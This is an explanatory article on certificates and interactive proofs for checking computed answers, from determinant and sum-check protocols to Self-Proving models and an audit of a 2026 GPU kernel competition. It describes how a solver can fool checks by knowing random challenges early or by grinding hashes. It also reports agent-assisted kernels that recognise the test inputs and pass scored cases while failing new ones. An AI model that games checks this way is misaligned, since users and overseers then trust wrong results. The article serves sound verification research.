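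A standard way to compute the determinant exactly is to find it modulo many primes and combine the residues. With twelve-digit primes, this takes about 205 primes and roughly 70 billion multiplications. Producing the proof takes a few billion more with ordinary methods, because the solver needs to compute the two polynomials and w modulo only one prime.

The protocol does not depend on how the solver finds its answers, so a model can use any software or shortcut. But a correct determinant will fail the check if the polynomial or vector supplied with it is wrong. Kaltofen reports no trial with an AI system.

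*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* gives related protocols for other matrix problems, including characteristic and minimal polynomials. In later work, Dumas, Kaltofen and colleagues give a determinant protocol for dense matrices that takes the solver less time and uses a number of messages proportional to n.

### Commitment before the random choice

All of these guarantees require the solver to commit to its answer before it has access to the random numbers. If a model had access to the vector t = (1, 1) before Freivalds' check, it could return (44, 49) instead of (43, 50) as the second row of the product and still pass, because both rows sum to 93. A user who asks the model for both the product and the "random" vector therefore has no guarantee.

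In the determinant protocol, the solver must state the determinant before receiving p and send f before receiving r. A solver given p = 101 in advance could claim −2 + 101 = 99 and pass every test with otherwise correct messages. A solver given r = 5 in advance could claim −3 and send λ² + 79λ − 3 as f, with the true h. The false claim would pass because this polynomial equals 13 at r = 5, as the true f does.

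A live exchange requires the checker to be present while the solver works, and a third party who reads the messages later can't tell whether the solver knew the random numbers in advance. The *Fiat–Shamir method* removes the need for a live checker by having the solver compute each random number from its own earlier messages with a cryptographic hash function, whose output changes unpredictably whenever the input changes. In Kaltofen's example, p is a hash of A and Δ, and r is a hash of A, Δ, p and the two polynomials. Anyone can recompute the hashes later and check the whole proof from a file.

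The hash has to cover every earlier message. Dumas and colleagues specify this, but the example formula for r in Kaltofen leaves out u and s. A solver could then compute r first and choose u and s to fit. Suppose it has fixed the false determinant −3 and the polynomials λ² − 2λ − 3 and λ − 1, and the hash gives r = 5. The proof fails with u = 1 and s = 0, as above, but every test passes if the solver switches to u = 87 and s = 7. Adding u and s to the hashed data prevents this.

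The method also gives the solver unlimited attempts. In a live exchange, the false claim of −3 has one chance in 99 of passing. With a hash function, the solver can privately try different false polynomials until one produces an r that lets the claim pass, which takes about a hundred attempts. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues call this a grinding attack in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*. Its chance of success is roughly the number of hash evaluations times the chance of passing a check with a single random choice. A probability of 3 in a billion is low enough for a live check, but a computer can make a billion attempts. The usual remedy is a much larger prime. For n = 1,000, a prime of more than 40 digits raises the expected number of attempts above 10³⁸. An agent that regenerates its proof until the check accepts it is running the same search, even if nobody intended it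 to cheat.

Even a large prime doesn't give an unconditional guarantee. The usual security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, but no real hash function is one. Kaltofen cites a 2003 paper by Goldwasser and Kalai, who constructed protocols that are secure with a live checker but insecure when any real hash function replaces it. Kaltofen suggests a cloud server that hands out random bits only after the solver has deposited the next part of its proof. The checker can then inspect the time stamps. If the server also logged every request, the checker could see repeated attempts.

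Kaltofen also describes a proof for the determinant that needs neither a live exchange nor a hash. The solver writes down the steps of a known determinant algorithm, and the checker applies Freivalds' check to each matrix product. This proof is about n times as long. The solver can choose only how to multiply the matrices, because the algorithm fixes everything else.

### Sum-check and GKR

Freivalds' check and the determinant protocol each handle one kind of problem. Protocols for general computations mostly build on the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990. It checks the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones for its variables. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains the protocol step by step.

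The polynomial xy + 2yz + 3xz has eight values when each variable is 0 or 1, and they add up to 12. In practice, both sides would calculate modulo a large prime.

- The solver claims 12 and sends the sum with x left open, which is 8x + 2. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, then draws x = 5, where it equals 42.
- The solver fixes x = 5, leaves y open and sends 12y + 15. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 42, so the checker draws y = 3, which gives 51.
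- The solver sends 21z + 15, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. The checker draws z = 7, which gives 162, and calculates the original polynomial at (5, 3, 7). This also gives 162, so it accepts.

A solver that gives 13 as the answer has to start with a false polynomial, such as 9x + 2. At x = 5 this polynomial equals 47 instead of 42, so the solver then has to justify another false value. The error escapes detection only if the checker happens to draw a point where the false and true polynomials agree. For v variables of degree at most d each, the chance that this happens in at least one round is at most vd/p.

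Sum-check can verify a result that depends on a matrix product without the verifier needing the product. For example, a standard way to count the triangles in a network is to square its table of links and combine the entries. For a network of 1,024 members, the solver can prove the count in 30 rounds by sending 90 numbers instead of the squared table's roughly one million entries. The proof adds little work for the solver compared with computing the square.

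The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, covers any calculation that can be arranged in layers of additions and multiplications. The solver first states the output. Sum-check then turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input is left, which the checker can test directly. For a billion operations in 100 equal layers, the solver sends fewer than 20,000 numbers. The connections between layers must follow a regular pattern, because otherwise the checker would have to examine every operation. The protocol saves the checker no work on a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, since the chain has as many layers as steps.

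This generality makes more work for the solver. It has to carry out the prescribed calculation operation by operation, even if there is a faster way to get the answer, and then compute its messages for every layer. In the original version, the solver's work could grow as a high power of the number of operations, but in later versions it grows in proportion to that number. Even so, GKR can make the solver many times slower for matrix multiplication, while a sum-check protocol designed for that task adds a fraction of a percent to the solver's running time. Dumas and colleagues give this overhead as a reason to design certificates for specific problems.

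### Sum-check with rounded numbers

The standard sum-check protocol compares numbers for exact equality, so rounding would make it reject honestly computed results. The same program can also give slightly different results on two runs, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order. The usual workaround is to convert the decimals to whole numbers and prove that the exact calculation on those was done correctly. The proof then covers only an approximation of the calculation the user wanted.

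Bitan and colleagues instead let the checker accept small differences in each round, which gives the solver a new way to cheat. In the example above, the false polynomial 9x + 2 differs from the true one by x, so if the checker draws x = 0.3, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.3. The solver can repeat this in every round. After 30 rounds with random numbers between 0 and 1, the error has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10¹³. The tolerance must therefore be far smaller than the errors the checker is meant to catch.

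The paper calculates the precision needed by a data owner who wants to prove that two lists of about a billion numbers, held by two hospitals, are essentially uncorrelated. To reject a false claim with probability at least one half, the checker's tolerance must be about 2¹¹¹ times smaller than the error in the claim. This requires about 33 extra decimal digits, more than twice what an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number holds. With 227 extra bits, the chance of accepting a false claim falls below one in a billion. Running sum-check exactly on such numbers would take around 1,800 bits, by the paper's estimate of how precision grows, so the approximate version still needs much less precision.

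The saving shrinks if the Fiat–Shamir method replaces the live checker, because a cheating solver can then retry each round until it makes a little progress. For a 30-round protocol with a soundness error of one in a billion, the paper's rough formula gives the solver about a one-in-four chance per round, so it needs only a few attempts at each. A non-interactive version would therefore need much more precision.

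Bitan and colleagues have not yet extended the method to GKR because the Schwartz–Zippel lemma has no useful approximate version for several variables. A polynomial can be close to zero at most points and still be large at others. They also have no full implementation, so nobody has measured how much time the approximate protocol would save on real floating-point work.

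## A greatest common divisor that comes with its own proof

The determinant protocol works only if the solver can't predict the checker's random numbers. For some problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers (the largest number that divides both), the solver can send a certificate that proves the answer without random numbers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of 212 and 159, whose greatest common divisor is 53.

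The solver sends 53 together with the numbers 1 and −1. The checker then confirms two facts:

- 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
- 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

53 divides both 212 and 159, so it is a common divisor. No common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, 212 − 159 = 53. For any other pair a and b, the solver sends integers x and y for which xa + yb equals the claimed divisor, and the same argument applies.

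A wrong positive answer fails at least one test, whatever integers x and y come with it. The answer 1 divides both 212 and 159, but 212x + 159y equals 53 × (4x + 3y), which is a multiple of 53 and so can't equal 1. The answer 106 passes the second test because it equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it doesn't divide 159. In general, an answer that passes the first test divides the greatest common divisor, and an answer that passes the second is a multiple of it. Only the greatest common divisor and its negative do both, so the checker also has to reject negative answers such as −53.

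The soundness error is therefore zero. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, even if the solver has access to the checker's exact procedure and can try any number of certificates.

The solver finds x and y with an extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 46 and 39, the steps are:

- 46 = 1 × 39 + 7
- 39 = 5 × 7 + 4
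- 7 = 1 × 4 + 3
- 4 = 1 × 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 1, so the greatest common divisor of 39 and 46 is 1. Working back through the equations gives 13 × 39 − 11 × 46 = 507 − 506 = 1.

The check always takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, while Euclid's algorithm can need 18 divisions for numbers up to 10,000. For very long numbers, comparing these counts overstates the savings, because one long multiplication by schoolbook methods takes about as much work as the whole of Euclid's algorithm. The certificate is then useful mainly for exposing mistakes, although testing the equation modulo a random prime would reduce the work of checking.

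### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with every answer. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm does this, unlike the plain version. The checker accepts an answer only if the certificate proves it correct for the given input, so it rejects a correct answer if the certificate is faulty.

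Without the extra output, a checker could not test a yes-or-no answer faster than any program could compute it. If it could, one could compute the answer faster by giving the checker both "yes" and "no" and keeping the one it accepted, which is a contradiction.

The definition requires that it be easy to test whether a certificate is valid, and easy to prove that a valid certificate implies a correct answer. McConnell and colleagues leave "easy" informal, but they want a checker so much simpler than the algorithm that a programmer can be expected to write it correctly. The second requirement excludes a full log of the computation, which is easy to replay, because proving that the log implies a correct answer means proving the whole program correct. The first excludes an empty certificate, which needs no such proof but leaves the checker to solve the problem itself.

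Blum and Kannan's checkers, by contrast, mostly test programs that return only an answer, and they don't have to be simple.

To check a greatest common divisor, users only need to understand that a common divisor of two numbers also divides any sum of their multiples. They don't need the harder proof that a certificate, meaning a suitable x and y, exists for every pair.

As with the misdated payments, a valid certificate doesn't rule out wrong inputs. If a model misreads 212 and 195 as 212 and 159, it can give an answer of 53 with a valid proof for the wrong pair. The checker will reject that answer only if it takes the numbers from the user's question instead of the model's reply.

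Some certificates also depend on an assumption about the input. A program that searches a sorted list for 40 can prove that 40 is missing by pointing to the adjacent entries 37 and 42. This proves nothing if the list isn't sorted, and checking the order of the whole list would take longer than the search.

### Certificates for an optimum, a prime and an impossibility

A *linear program* is the problem of finding the best plan when profit and resource use are proportional to the quantities chosen. Suppose a workshop earns 4 dollars on a box and 7 on a crate. A box takes 2 hours of sawing and 1 of assembly, a crate takes 1 and 3, and the workshop has 10 hours for sawing and 15 for assembly. A model's answer is 3 boxes and 4 crates, which uses all the available hours and earns 40 dollars. The certificate that this is optimal is a price for each kind of hour, here 1 dollar for sawing and 2 for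 assembly. At these prices a box uses 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 dollars of time and a crate uses 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Each product's profit equals the value of the time it uses, so no plan can earn more than the value of the available hours, which is 10 × 1 + 15 × 2 = 40 dollars. These prices solve a second linear program, the *dual* of the first.

Most software for linear programs rounds its numbers, so the two totals may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the software also reports which limits the best plan uses up, and the checker solves the corresponding equations again in exact fractions. Such software can also make errors much larger than rounding errors. Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 as the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1, a certificate that no such x exists.

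Prime numbers also have certificates, which Vaughan Pratt described in 1975. The earlier multiplication of 89 by 97 confirmed that they are factors of 8,633 but didn't show that they are prime. A certificate for 97 consists of the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The checker raises 5 to the powers 96, 96/2 = 48 and 96/3 = 32, and divides each result by 97. The first remainder must be 1, and the other two must not be 1. The remainders are 1, 96 and 35.

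These remainders imply that no power of 5 below the 96th leaves a remainder of 1. The first 96 powers therefore leave 96 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 96. None of them can share a factor with 97, because multiplying any of them by some power of 5 leaves 1. So 97 is prime. For a 100-digit prime, computing each power takes a few hundred multiplications. Producing the certificate can be much harder, because the solver has to factor the number just below the prime, and any large prime among those factors needs a certificate of its own.

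The third example is a proof that a logical formula has no solution. Programs called SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. If they find some, the values are the certificate. If none exist, the solver can log the steps that led to a contradiction. Take four conditions on A and B: "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". The log needs three lines:

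1. The first two conditions imply A.
2. The last two imply not A.
3. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other.

The checker tests each line against earlier ones without searching for a solution. But a log can be enormous. In 2016, one that settled a question about colouring whole numbers filled about 200 terabytes. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) presents a way to certify whether two networks have the same structure, and size is a milder problem there. Checking a proof takes time almost proportional to its length, but the proof is usually much larger than the networks.

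### How LEDA came to use certificates

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began LEDA, a software library of data structures and algorithms, in 1989. In 1991 the library gained a program that tests whether a network is planar, meaning that one can draw it on paper without links crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the program contained a bug that took them some days to find.

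They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check. The program already returned a description of a drawing when a network was planar, so they had it also return a part that can't be drawn without crossings when the network was non-planar. By Kuratowski's theorem, every non-planar network contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along the links. One pattern is five points that are all linked to one another, and the other is two groups of three points, with each point linked to all three in the other group.

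The theorem is hard to prove, but users only need to know that neither pattern is planar. For the five points, this follows from Euler's formula. In a connected drawing without crossings, the number of points plus the number of regions equals the number of links plus two, so five points and ten links would require seven regions. Each region has at least three links on its border, and each link borders at most two regions, so ten links allow at most six regions.

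The first certifying version was much slower than the original because it removed links one at a time and retested the network after each removal. Mehlhorn and Näher later developed one whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The planarity checkers have 130 lines of code, compared with 900 for the program they check.

According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019), LEDA adopted certificates throughout its graph algorithms from about 1995. By 2010, several years of heavy use had not revealed an error in any of them, though an error could still have escaped notice if a checker had accepted a wrong answer.

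One of the checkers had a flaw. It tested solutions to the matching problem, where the goal is to form as many pairs of people as possible when only some pairs can work together and nobody can be in two pairs. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat can all work with one another and Dan can work with nobody. Only one pair is possible, and the certificate puts Ann, Ben and Cat in a group of three, which can yield at most one pair. The checker confirmed this limit and counted the claimed pairs, but it never tested whether the people in them could work together, so it would have accepted "Ann and Dan".

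The checker is only 26 lines long, and the team that wrote it had considered it obviously correct. They found the flaw when they tried to prove a version of it correct with proof software. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a method for such proofs. A formal proof that a checker is correct also provides a formal proof of each answer it accepts. Abdulaziz and colleagues report that the team also considered verifying the matching program itself, but estimated that this would take several person-years.

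### Self-Proving models

A certifying algorithm follows steps written by a person. Amit and colleagues asked whether a neural network could instead learn to produce certificates from examples. They call a model *Self-Proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and gets a fixed, hand-written checker to accept it. In the first experiment of this kind, they trained small networks with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two integers up to 10,000, then tested them on 1,000 pairs that were not in the training data.

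| Training method | Correct | Proved | Correct but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none | 99.8% |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Answers and certificates, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Certificates with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The second method added the coefficients x and y to each training example. The third started with a model that could already prove some answers and trained it only on its own certificates that the checker accepted. This required no more worked examples, but it took four million training iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. The last method placed some steps of Euclid's algorithm before the final coefficients. It reached 96% in 100,000 iterations, and each run in a related set of experiments took about 75 minutes.

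The models trained on intermediate steps had only a fixed number of steps in their training examples. They also proved answers for some pairs on which Euclid's algorithm needs more steps, so they did not merely copy out the algorithm.

The gap between the two percentages in each row is the share of answers that are correct but have faulty certificates. With the second method, 1,000 pairs give about 988 correct answers, of which 603 have valid certificates. The checker rejects the other 385 along with all 12 wrong answers. Every accepted answer is proven correct, but about 97% of the rejected ones are correct too, so a rejection is only weak evidence of a wrong answer.

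The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the most useful. About two in every 1,000 answers from the first model are wrong, and nothing in its output shows which ones. With the last method, the user can rely on 960 of every 1,000 answers and recompute the other 40. The share of answers accepted is also a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a user can measure it on new problems without an answer key.

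A short program computes greatest common divisors and their coefficients without error, so this task doesn't need a neural network. The experiment shows, for one easy problem, that a model can learn to prove its answers. Amit and colleagues trained a model specifically for this task and note that their methods would require a new model for each additional task.

### Certificates from current models

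More recent work asks general language models for certificates instead of training a small network for each problem. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, tested a group of weak to mid-range current models. In one kind of problem, a rule multiplies two inputs by fixed unknown numbers, adds the results and takes the remainder modulo a prime. Suppose the prime is 5 and the rule gives 3 for (1, 1) and 4 for (1, 2). It must then give 2 for (2, 3), because (2, 3) is the sum of the two example inputs and 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. When the examples determine the answer, the certificate states how to combine them. Otherwise, it is a pair of rules that fit all the examples but give different answers to the question.

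On a certificate with several parts, the share of fully correct responses stayed near zero for all but one system, while scores that gave credit for individual parts rose gradually from weaker to stronger models. Alpay and Alakkad explain that if a model gets each part right with probability s, independently of the others, it gets all k parts right with probability sᵏ. With ten parts, 90% accuracy on each gives a valid certificate 35% of the time, and 99% accuracy gives one 90% of the time. A model can therefore get most parts right and still score low on complete certificates.

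They also analyse a loop in which the checker returns its reasons for rejecting a certificate and the model tries again. The checkers never accept a wrong answer, so more attempts can only add correct answers. The gain depends on whether the model can use the feedback, and the loop doesn't help a model that can't do the arithmetic.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) addresses harder problems, such as proving that a control system is stable. A common certificate of stability is a measure of distance from the desired state that always shrinks as the system runs. A language-model agent proposes the certificate, and an automated solver tests each condition. If the solver times out or is inconclusive, the agent writes a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The method verified 77.1% of the cases in its benchmark. The rest remain undecided, because failing to certify a system doesn't prove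 that it is unstable.

Other projects extend certificates beyond single answers. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents must convince a checker through interactive protocols, so the benchmark can include claims whose truth its designers don't know. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies certificates to whole chains of model calls.

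Some related work replaces the fixed checker with a trained model. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can follow it, without changing the answer. Separating the two jobs could avoid the small loss of accuracy that Amit and colleagues saw when one network did both. But the verifier only estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so its approval is not a proof. Human reviewers have a similar weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person can misjudge even a prescribed check.

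### Problems without short certificates

Many problems have no known short certificate. A 300-kilometre delivery route proves that a route of that length exists, but nobody knows a kind of certificate that is always short and proves that no shorter route exists. McConnell and colleagues show that a yes-or-no problem can have short, quickly checkable certificates for every input only if both its "yes" and its "no" answers have short proofs. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems with easily checked "yes" answers, including whether a route shorter than a given length exists, lack short proofs for some "no" answers. Researchers have still certified the best solutions to many large instances of such problems.

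In principle, any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can return a certificate with little extra computation. The certificate consists of the program, its proof and a record of the run. McConnell and colleagues admit that this is impractical, and checking such a certificate means going through the entire run again. The difficulty is finding certificates that take much less work to check than the original computation took.

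Someone has to find a certifying algorithm separately for each problem. By 2010, researchers had more than 100, but the best one for testing whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two points was much slower than the ordinary algorithms. Researchers have since found one whose running time, like that of the ordinary algorithms, is proportional to the size of the network. Designing a checker also requires an exact statement of the problem. While writing checkers for LEDA, Mehlhorn and Näher discovered that some of its specifications had unstated assumptions, such as that every point in a network has at least one link.

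It may be possible to prove an answer wrong even when there is no certificate for correct answers. For example, a route of 290 kilometres refutes the claim that the shortest route is 300 kilometres. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes to evaluate models in this way on questions whose full answers people can't check. Critics look for an error that can be confirmed from a short excerpt of the answer. If they find none, the answer may still be wrong.

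## AI-written matrix software checked by its residuals

Certificates like those for greatest common divisors rely on exact arithmetic. Most scientific and engineering software rounds its numbers, so a checker needs a tolerance, as in the interest rate example, and its user needs to know what a small discrepancy implies about the result. Both needs arose in a 2026 competition for fast matrix programs, some written with AI agents.

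### Why rounded results need a tolerance

The solution of 49x = 1 is 1/49. The common 64-bit floating-point format can only store a number close to 1/49, and multiplying that number by 49 gives 0.9999999999999999, so a residual check must allow some tolerance even for the best answer the format can hold.

Longer calculations need a larger tolerance because rounding errors add up. In the 64-bit format, adding 2⁻⁵³ to 1 gives 1 again, because the sum falls halfway between two storable numbers and rounds down. A program that does this a million times still has 1, although the true sum is larger by about 10⁻¹⁰. Demmel, Henry and colleagues use a similar example in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) to show that the error can grow in proportion to the number of terms. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, makes the worst-case error much smaller. Two correct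 programs can therefore return different answers if they add the same numbers in a different order.

The BLAS in that title is a standard set of basic matrix routines. The paper grades matrix multiplication programs by the error bound they meet. For grade A, the error allowed in each entry of the product scales with the numbers used to compute that entry. For grade C, the allowed error is the same for every entry and scales with the largest numbers in the two matrices. If those largest numbers multiply to a million and the tolerance is one part in a million, a program can return 0 for an entry whose true value is 1 and still meet grade C. A user who needs the small entries to be accurate has to ask for a stricter tolerance, which rules out some of the fastest methods.

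### A small residual with a large error

The *residual* of a claimed solution is the amount by which it fails to satisfy its equation. The *forward error* is its distance from the true solution. A checker can compute the residual without knowing the true solution, but users usually care about the forward error.

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution (1, 1). In matrix form they are Ax = b, where A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0001) and b = (2, 2.0001). If a program returns (2, 0) instead, multiplying A by that answer gives (2, 2), so the residual is (0, 0.0001), or 0.005% of b. A checker with a tolerance of 0.001 accepts this answer, although both numbers in it are off by 1.

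The two equations describe nearly parallel lines. The point (2, 0) lies on one line and narrowly misses the other, as does every other point on the first line near their crossing. The *condition number* measures this sensitivity. It is the *norm* of A times the norm of its inverse, where the norm is a measure of a matrix's size and can be the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The inverse here has the rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000), so the condition number is 2.0001 × 20,001, or about 40,000.

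### From a residual to an accuracy guarantee

The textbook page *Conditioning of linear systems* derives the bound that connects the two quantities. Write x for the true solution, x̂ for the claimed one, r for the residual b − Ax̂, and κ for the condition number. Then

‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ × ‖r‖ / ‖b‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a vector, here its largest entry in absolute value. The error x − x̂ is the inverse of A times r, so it is no larger than the size of the inverse times ‖r‖. Since b = Ax, ‖b‖ is at most the size of A times ‖x‖. Combining the two facts gives the bound.

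For the answer (2, 0), the bound allows a relative error of up to 200%, and the actual error is 100%. The residual would have to be below about 0.00000005 to guarantee an error below 0.1%. The equations x + y = 2 and x − y = 0 also have the solution (1, 1), but their condition number is only 2, so a residual of 0.0001 guarantees an error of at most 0.01%.

Rounding numbers to store them can by itself make the solution inaccurate. Programs for graphics processors often use single precision, which keeps 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. Storing 1.0001 and 2.0001 in that format changes each by less than one part in ten million, but moves the exact solution of the equations to about (1.0012, 0.9988). As a rule of thumb, the solution loses about t digits of accuracy when the condition number is 10ᵗ.

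The checker must also carry enough digits. If it kept only four significant digits, it would round 2.0001 to 2.000 and compute a residual of zero for (2, 0).

A small residual proves that the answer is the exact solution of a nearby problem, in this case the one with b = (2, 2). If b came from measurements accurate to 0.01%, both (2, 0) and (1, 1) would fit the data, and no software could determine which was right. According to the University of Illinois's *Condition Numbers*, the standard elimination method with row swaps leaves a small residual whatever the condition number. A large residual therefore points to a fault in the program, while a small residual with a large condition number indicates that the problem is hard to solve accurately.

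Estimating the condition number takes little computation. Netlib's *Standard Error Analysis*, part of the guide to the LAPACK matrix library, says that solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ operations and that computing the exact condition number takes twice as many additional operations. An estimate takes only some multiple of n², so LAPACK uses estimates for most of its error bounds. These bounds very rarely understate the error, but specialists have constructed matrices for which they understate it badly, so such a bound is good evidence but not proof.

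### The GPU MODE competition

GPU MODE is a community of programmers who write *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. In the summer of 2026 it held four competitions for fast matrix kernels and invited entries from "you and your agents". That November, *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) presented an audit of the results.

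Two of the competitions were for QR factorisation, which writes a matrix A as a product QR. Q is *orthogonal*, meaning that its columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) is the product of Q, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and R, with rows (5, 2.2) and (0, 0.4). Programs use this factorisation to solve equations and fit curves to data.

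The competition's checker required every returned number to be finite and applied two residual tests:

- Factorisation: ‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖
- Orthogonality: ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε

Here n is the number of rows, Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged, and I is again the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, and ε is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next number in single precision. The orthogonality test is necessary because two matrices of zeros would pass the factorisation test with zero discrepancy. Both tolerances grow with n, as is standard, so the factorisation test allows a discrepancy of 0.008% of the norm of A for n = 32 and almost 1% for n = 4,096.

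An entry had to pass 22 test cases and then 12 scored cases, on which it was also timed. The winner of the second QR competition took 1.22 milliseconds. The baseline, which calls NVIDIA's QR routine, had a median time of 131 milliseconds, so the winner was 107 times faster. Participants often quote larger factors. *Auto-research with codex*, by the participant sankalp, reports a 232-fold speedup and twelfth place among 183, but it uses a baseline time of 419 milliseconds. Measured against the 131-millisecond median, the speedup is about 70-fold.

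### New inputs from the same generator

Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the five highest-ranked entries from that competition on 1,050 new test cases. They used the organisers' input generator and checker, and the same model of graphics processor. The cases combined the seven matrix sizes used in scoring with ten families of matrices, five conditioning settings and three random seeds. Some settings had no effect on some families, so only 945 of the inputs were distinct.

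| Program | Outputs rejected out of 1,050 | Share | Families with a failure, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 155 | 14.8% | 9 |
| Rank 2 | 46 | 4.4% | 2 |
| Rank 3 | 327 | 31.1% | 9 |
| Rank 4 | 3 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Rank 5 | 357 | 34.0% | 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Baseline with coarsely rounded inputs | 619 | 59.0% | 10 |

All five entries had passed every scored case. The baseline also passed all 1,050 new cases, so the tolerances could be met on these inputs.

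Some of the winner's failures were easy to spot because the kernel returned values that were infinite or not numbers. It did this on every *rank-deficient* matrix (one in which at least one column is a combination of the others) with 32, 176 or 352 rows. The runner-up failed only on matrices with rows of very different sizes and on batches that mixed several kinds of conditioning. The fourth-ranked entry sometimes called a standard QR routine instead of its own fast methods. The auditors identified these calls by outputs that matched NVIDIA's bit for bit, and none of those outputs failed.

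The last row of the table shows how often the checker caught one kind of error. To imitate a kernel that gives up accuracy for speed, the auditors rounded the inputs to 8 significant bits instead of 24 before calling the NVIDIA routine. The checker rejected all 300 outputs at the two smallest sizes but only 49 of the 450 at the three largest, because the tolerance there roughly matched or exceeded the rounding error.

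The organisers had already tightened the checker once. The winner of the first QR competition failed 193 of the 1,050 cases under the checker used in that round, and at least 750 under the later one.

The other competitions had similar results. The audit covered twenty entries across all four competitions. All twenty had passed the scored cases of their own rounds, but eighteen failed on further inputs. In the competition for eigendecomposition, another matrix factorisation, NVIDIA's own routine failed the checker on 38 inputs, and the auditors did not count an entry's failures on those inputs.

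The audit has some gaps. The authors ran the QR entries on slightly newer software than the competition had used, and they did not rerun the QR failures to see whether they recurred. They did rerun some failures in the competition for Cholesky factorisation, a related method. One entry that had failed on 85 inputs passed all 15 reruns, and the authors don't know why.

### Code that recognises the test inputs

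Four of the five QR entries contained code that detected inputs resembling one of the generator's constructions and handled them separately. For matrices with 1,024 rows, one entry checked four matrices from each batch. If those four matched the generator's nearly rank-deficient construction, it factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns for the whole batch. This saves time and is safe if the remaining columns add almost nothing new, but the entry never checked whether that was true of the other matrices in the batch.

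Fountoulakis and colleagues don't say how much of each entry an AI agent wrote. The fifth-ranked entrant described running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days, and had not worked with QR before. Agents that learn to satisfy checks cause wider problems in long runs. Demmel and colleagues describe a recent competition for the same task in which one of the fastest entrants had read neither the specification nor the code, which a language model had written. Other leading entries crashed on matrix sizes that were not in the test code.

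Test inputs that a program can't recognise are difficult to design. Demmel and colleagues wanted to detect Strassen-like algorithms, which multiply matrices with fewer operations but can have larger errors. They began by setting some rows and columns of the inputs to zero, so that the product should contain 768 zeros. Strassen's algorithm got 524 of them wrong because its rounding errors did not cancel. A version that first rescaled the rows and columns could detect the zero ones, and it got all 768 zeros right.

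They then arranged the zeros so that only 16 individual entries of the product should be zero, and the rescaling version got 14 wrong. An audience member at a talk suggested getting around this test by replacing every very small result with zero, and a program that did so passed. The next version of the test included tiny entries that should not be zero, and that program got 8 of 16 wrong. The team also lets users choose their own secret random seeds. It has no proof that the tests are impossible to game, but it expects that recognising them would take too much time to be worthwhile.

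### Testing a program and checking each output

The competition's checker rejected the bad outputs when Fountoulakis and colleagues ran it on the new cases. But the organisers had run it on a sample of inputs to decide whether to trust a program, and nobody would have run it on the outputs that users later received.

A sample gives little information about rare failures, even if the inputs are random. The fourth-ranked entry failed on 3 of 1,050 audit inputs, so it would pass twelve chosen at random 97% of the time. The fifth-ranked entry would pass twelve random audit inputs less than 1% of the time. It passed all twelve scored cases, but its author had been able to adjust it until it did.

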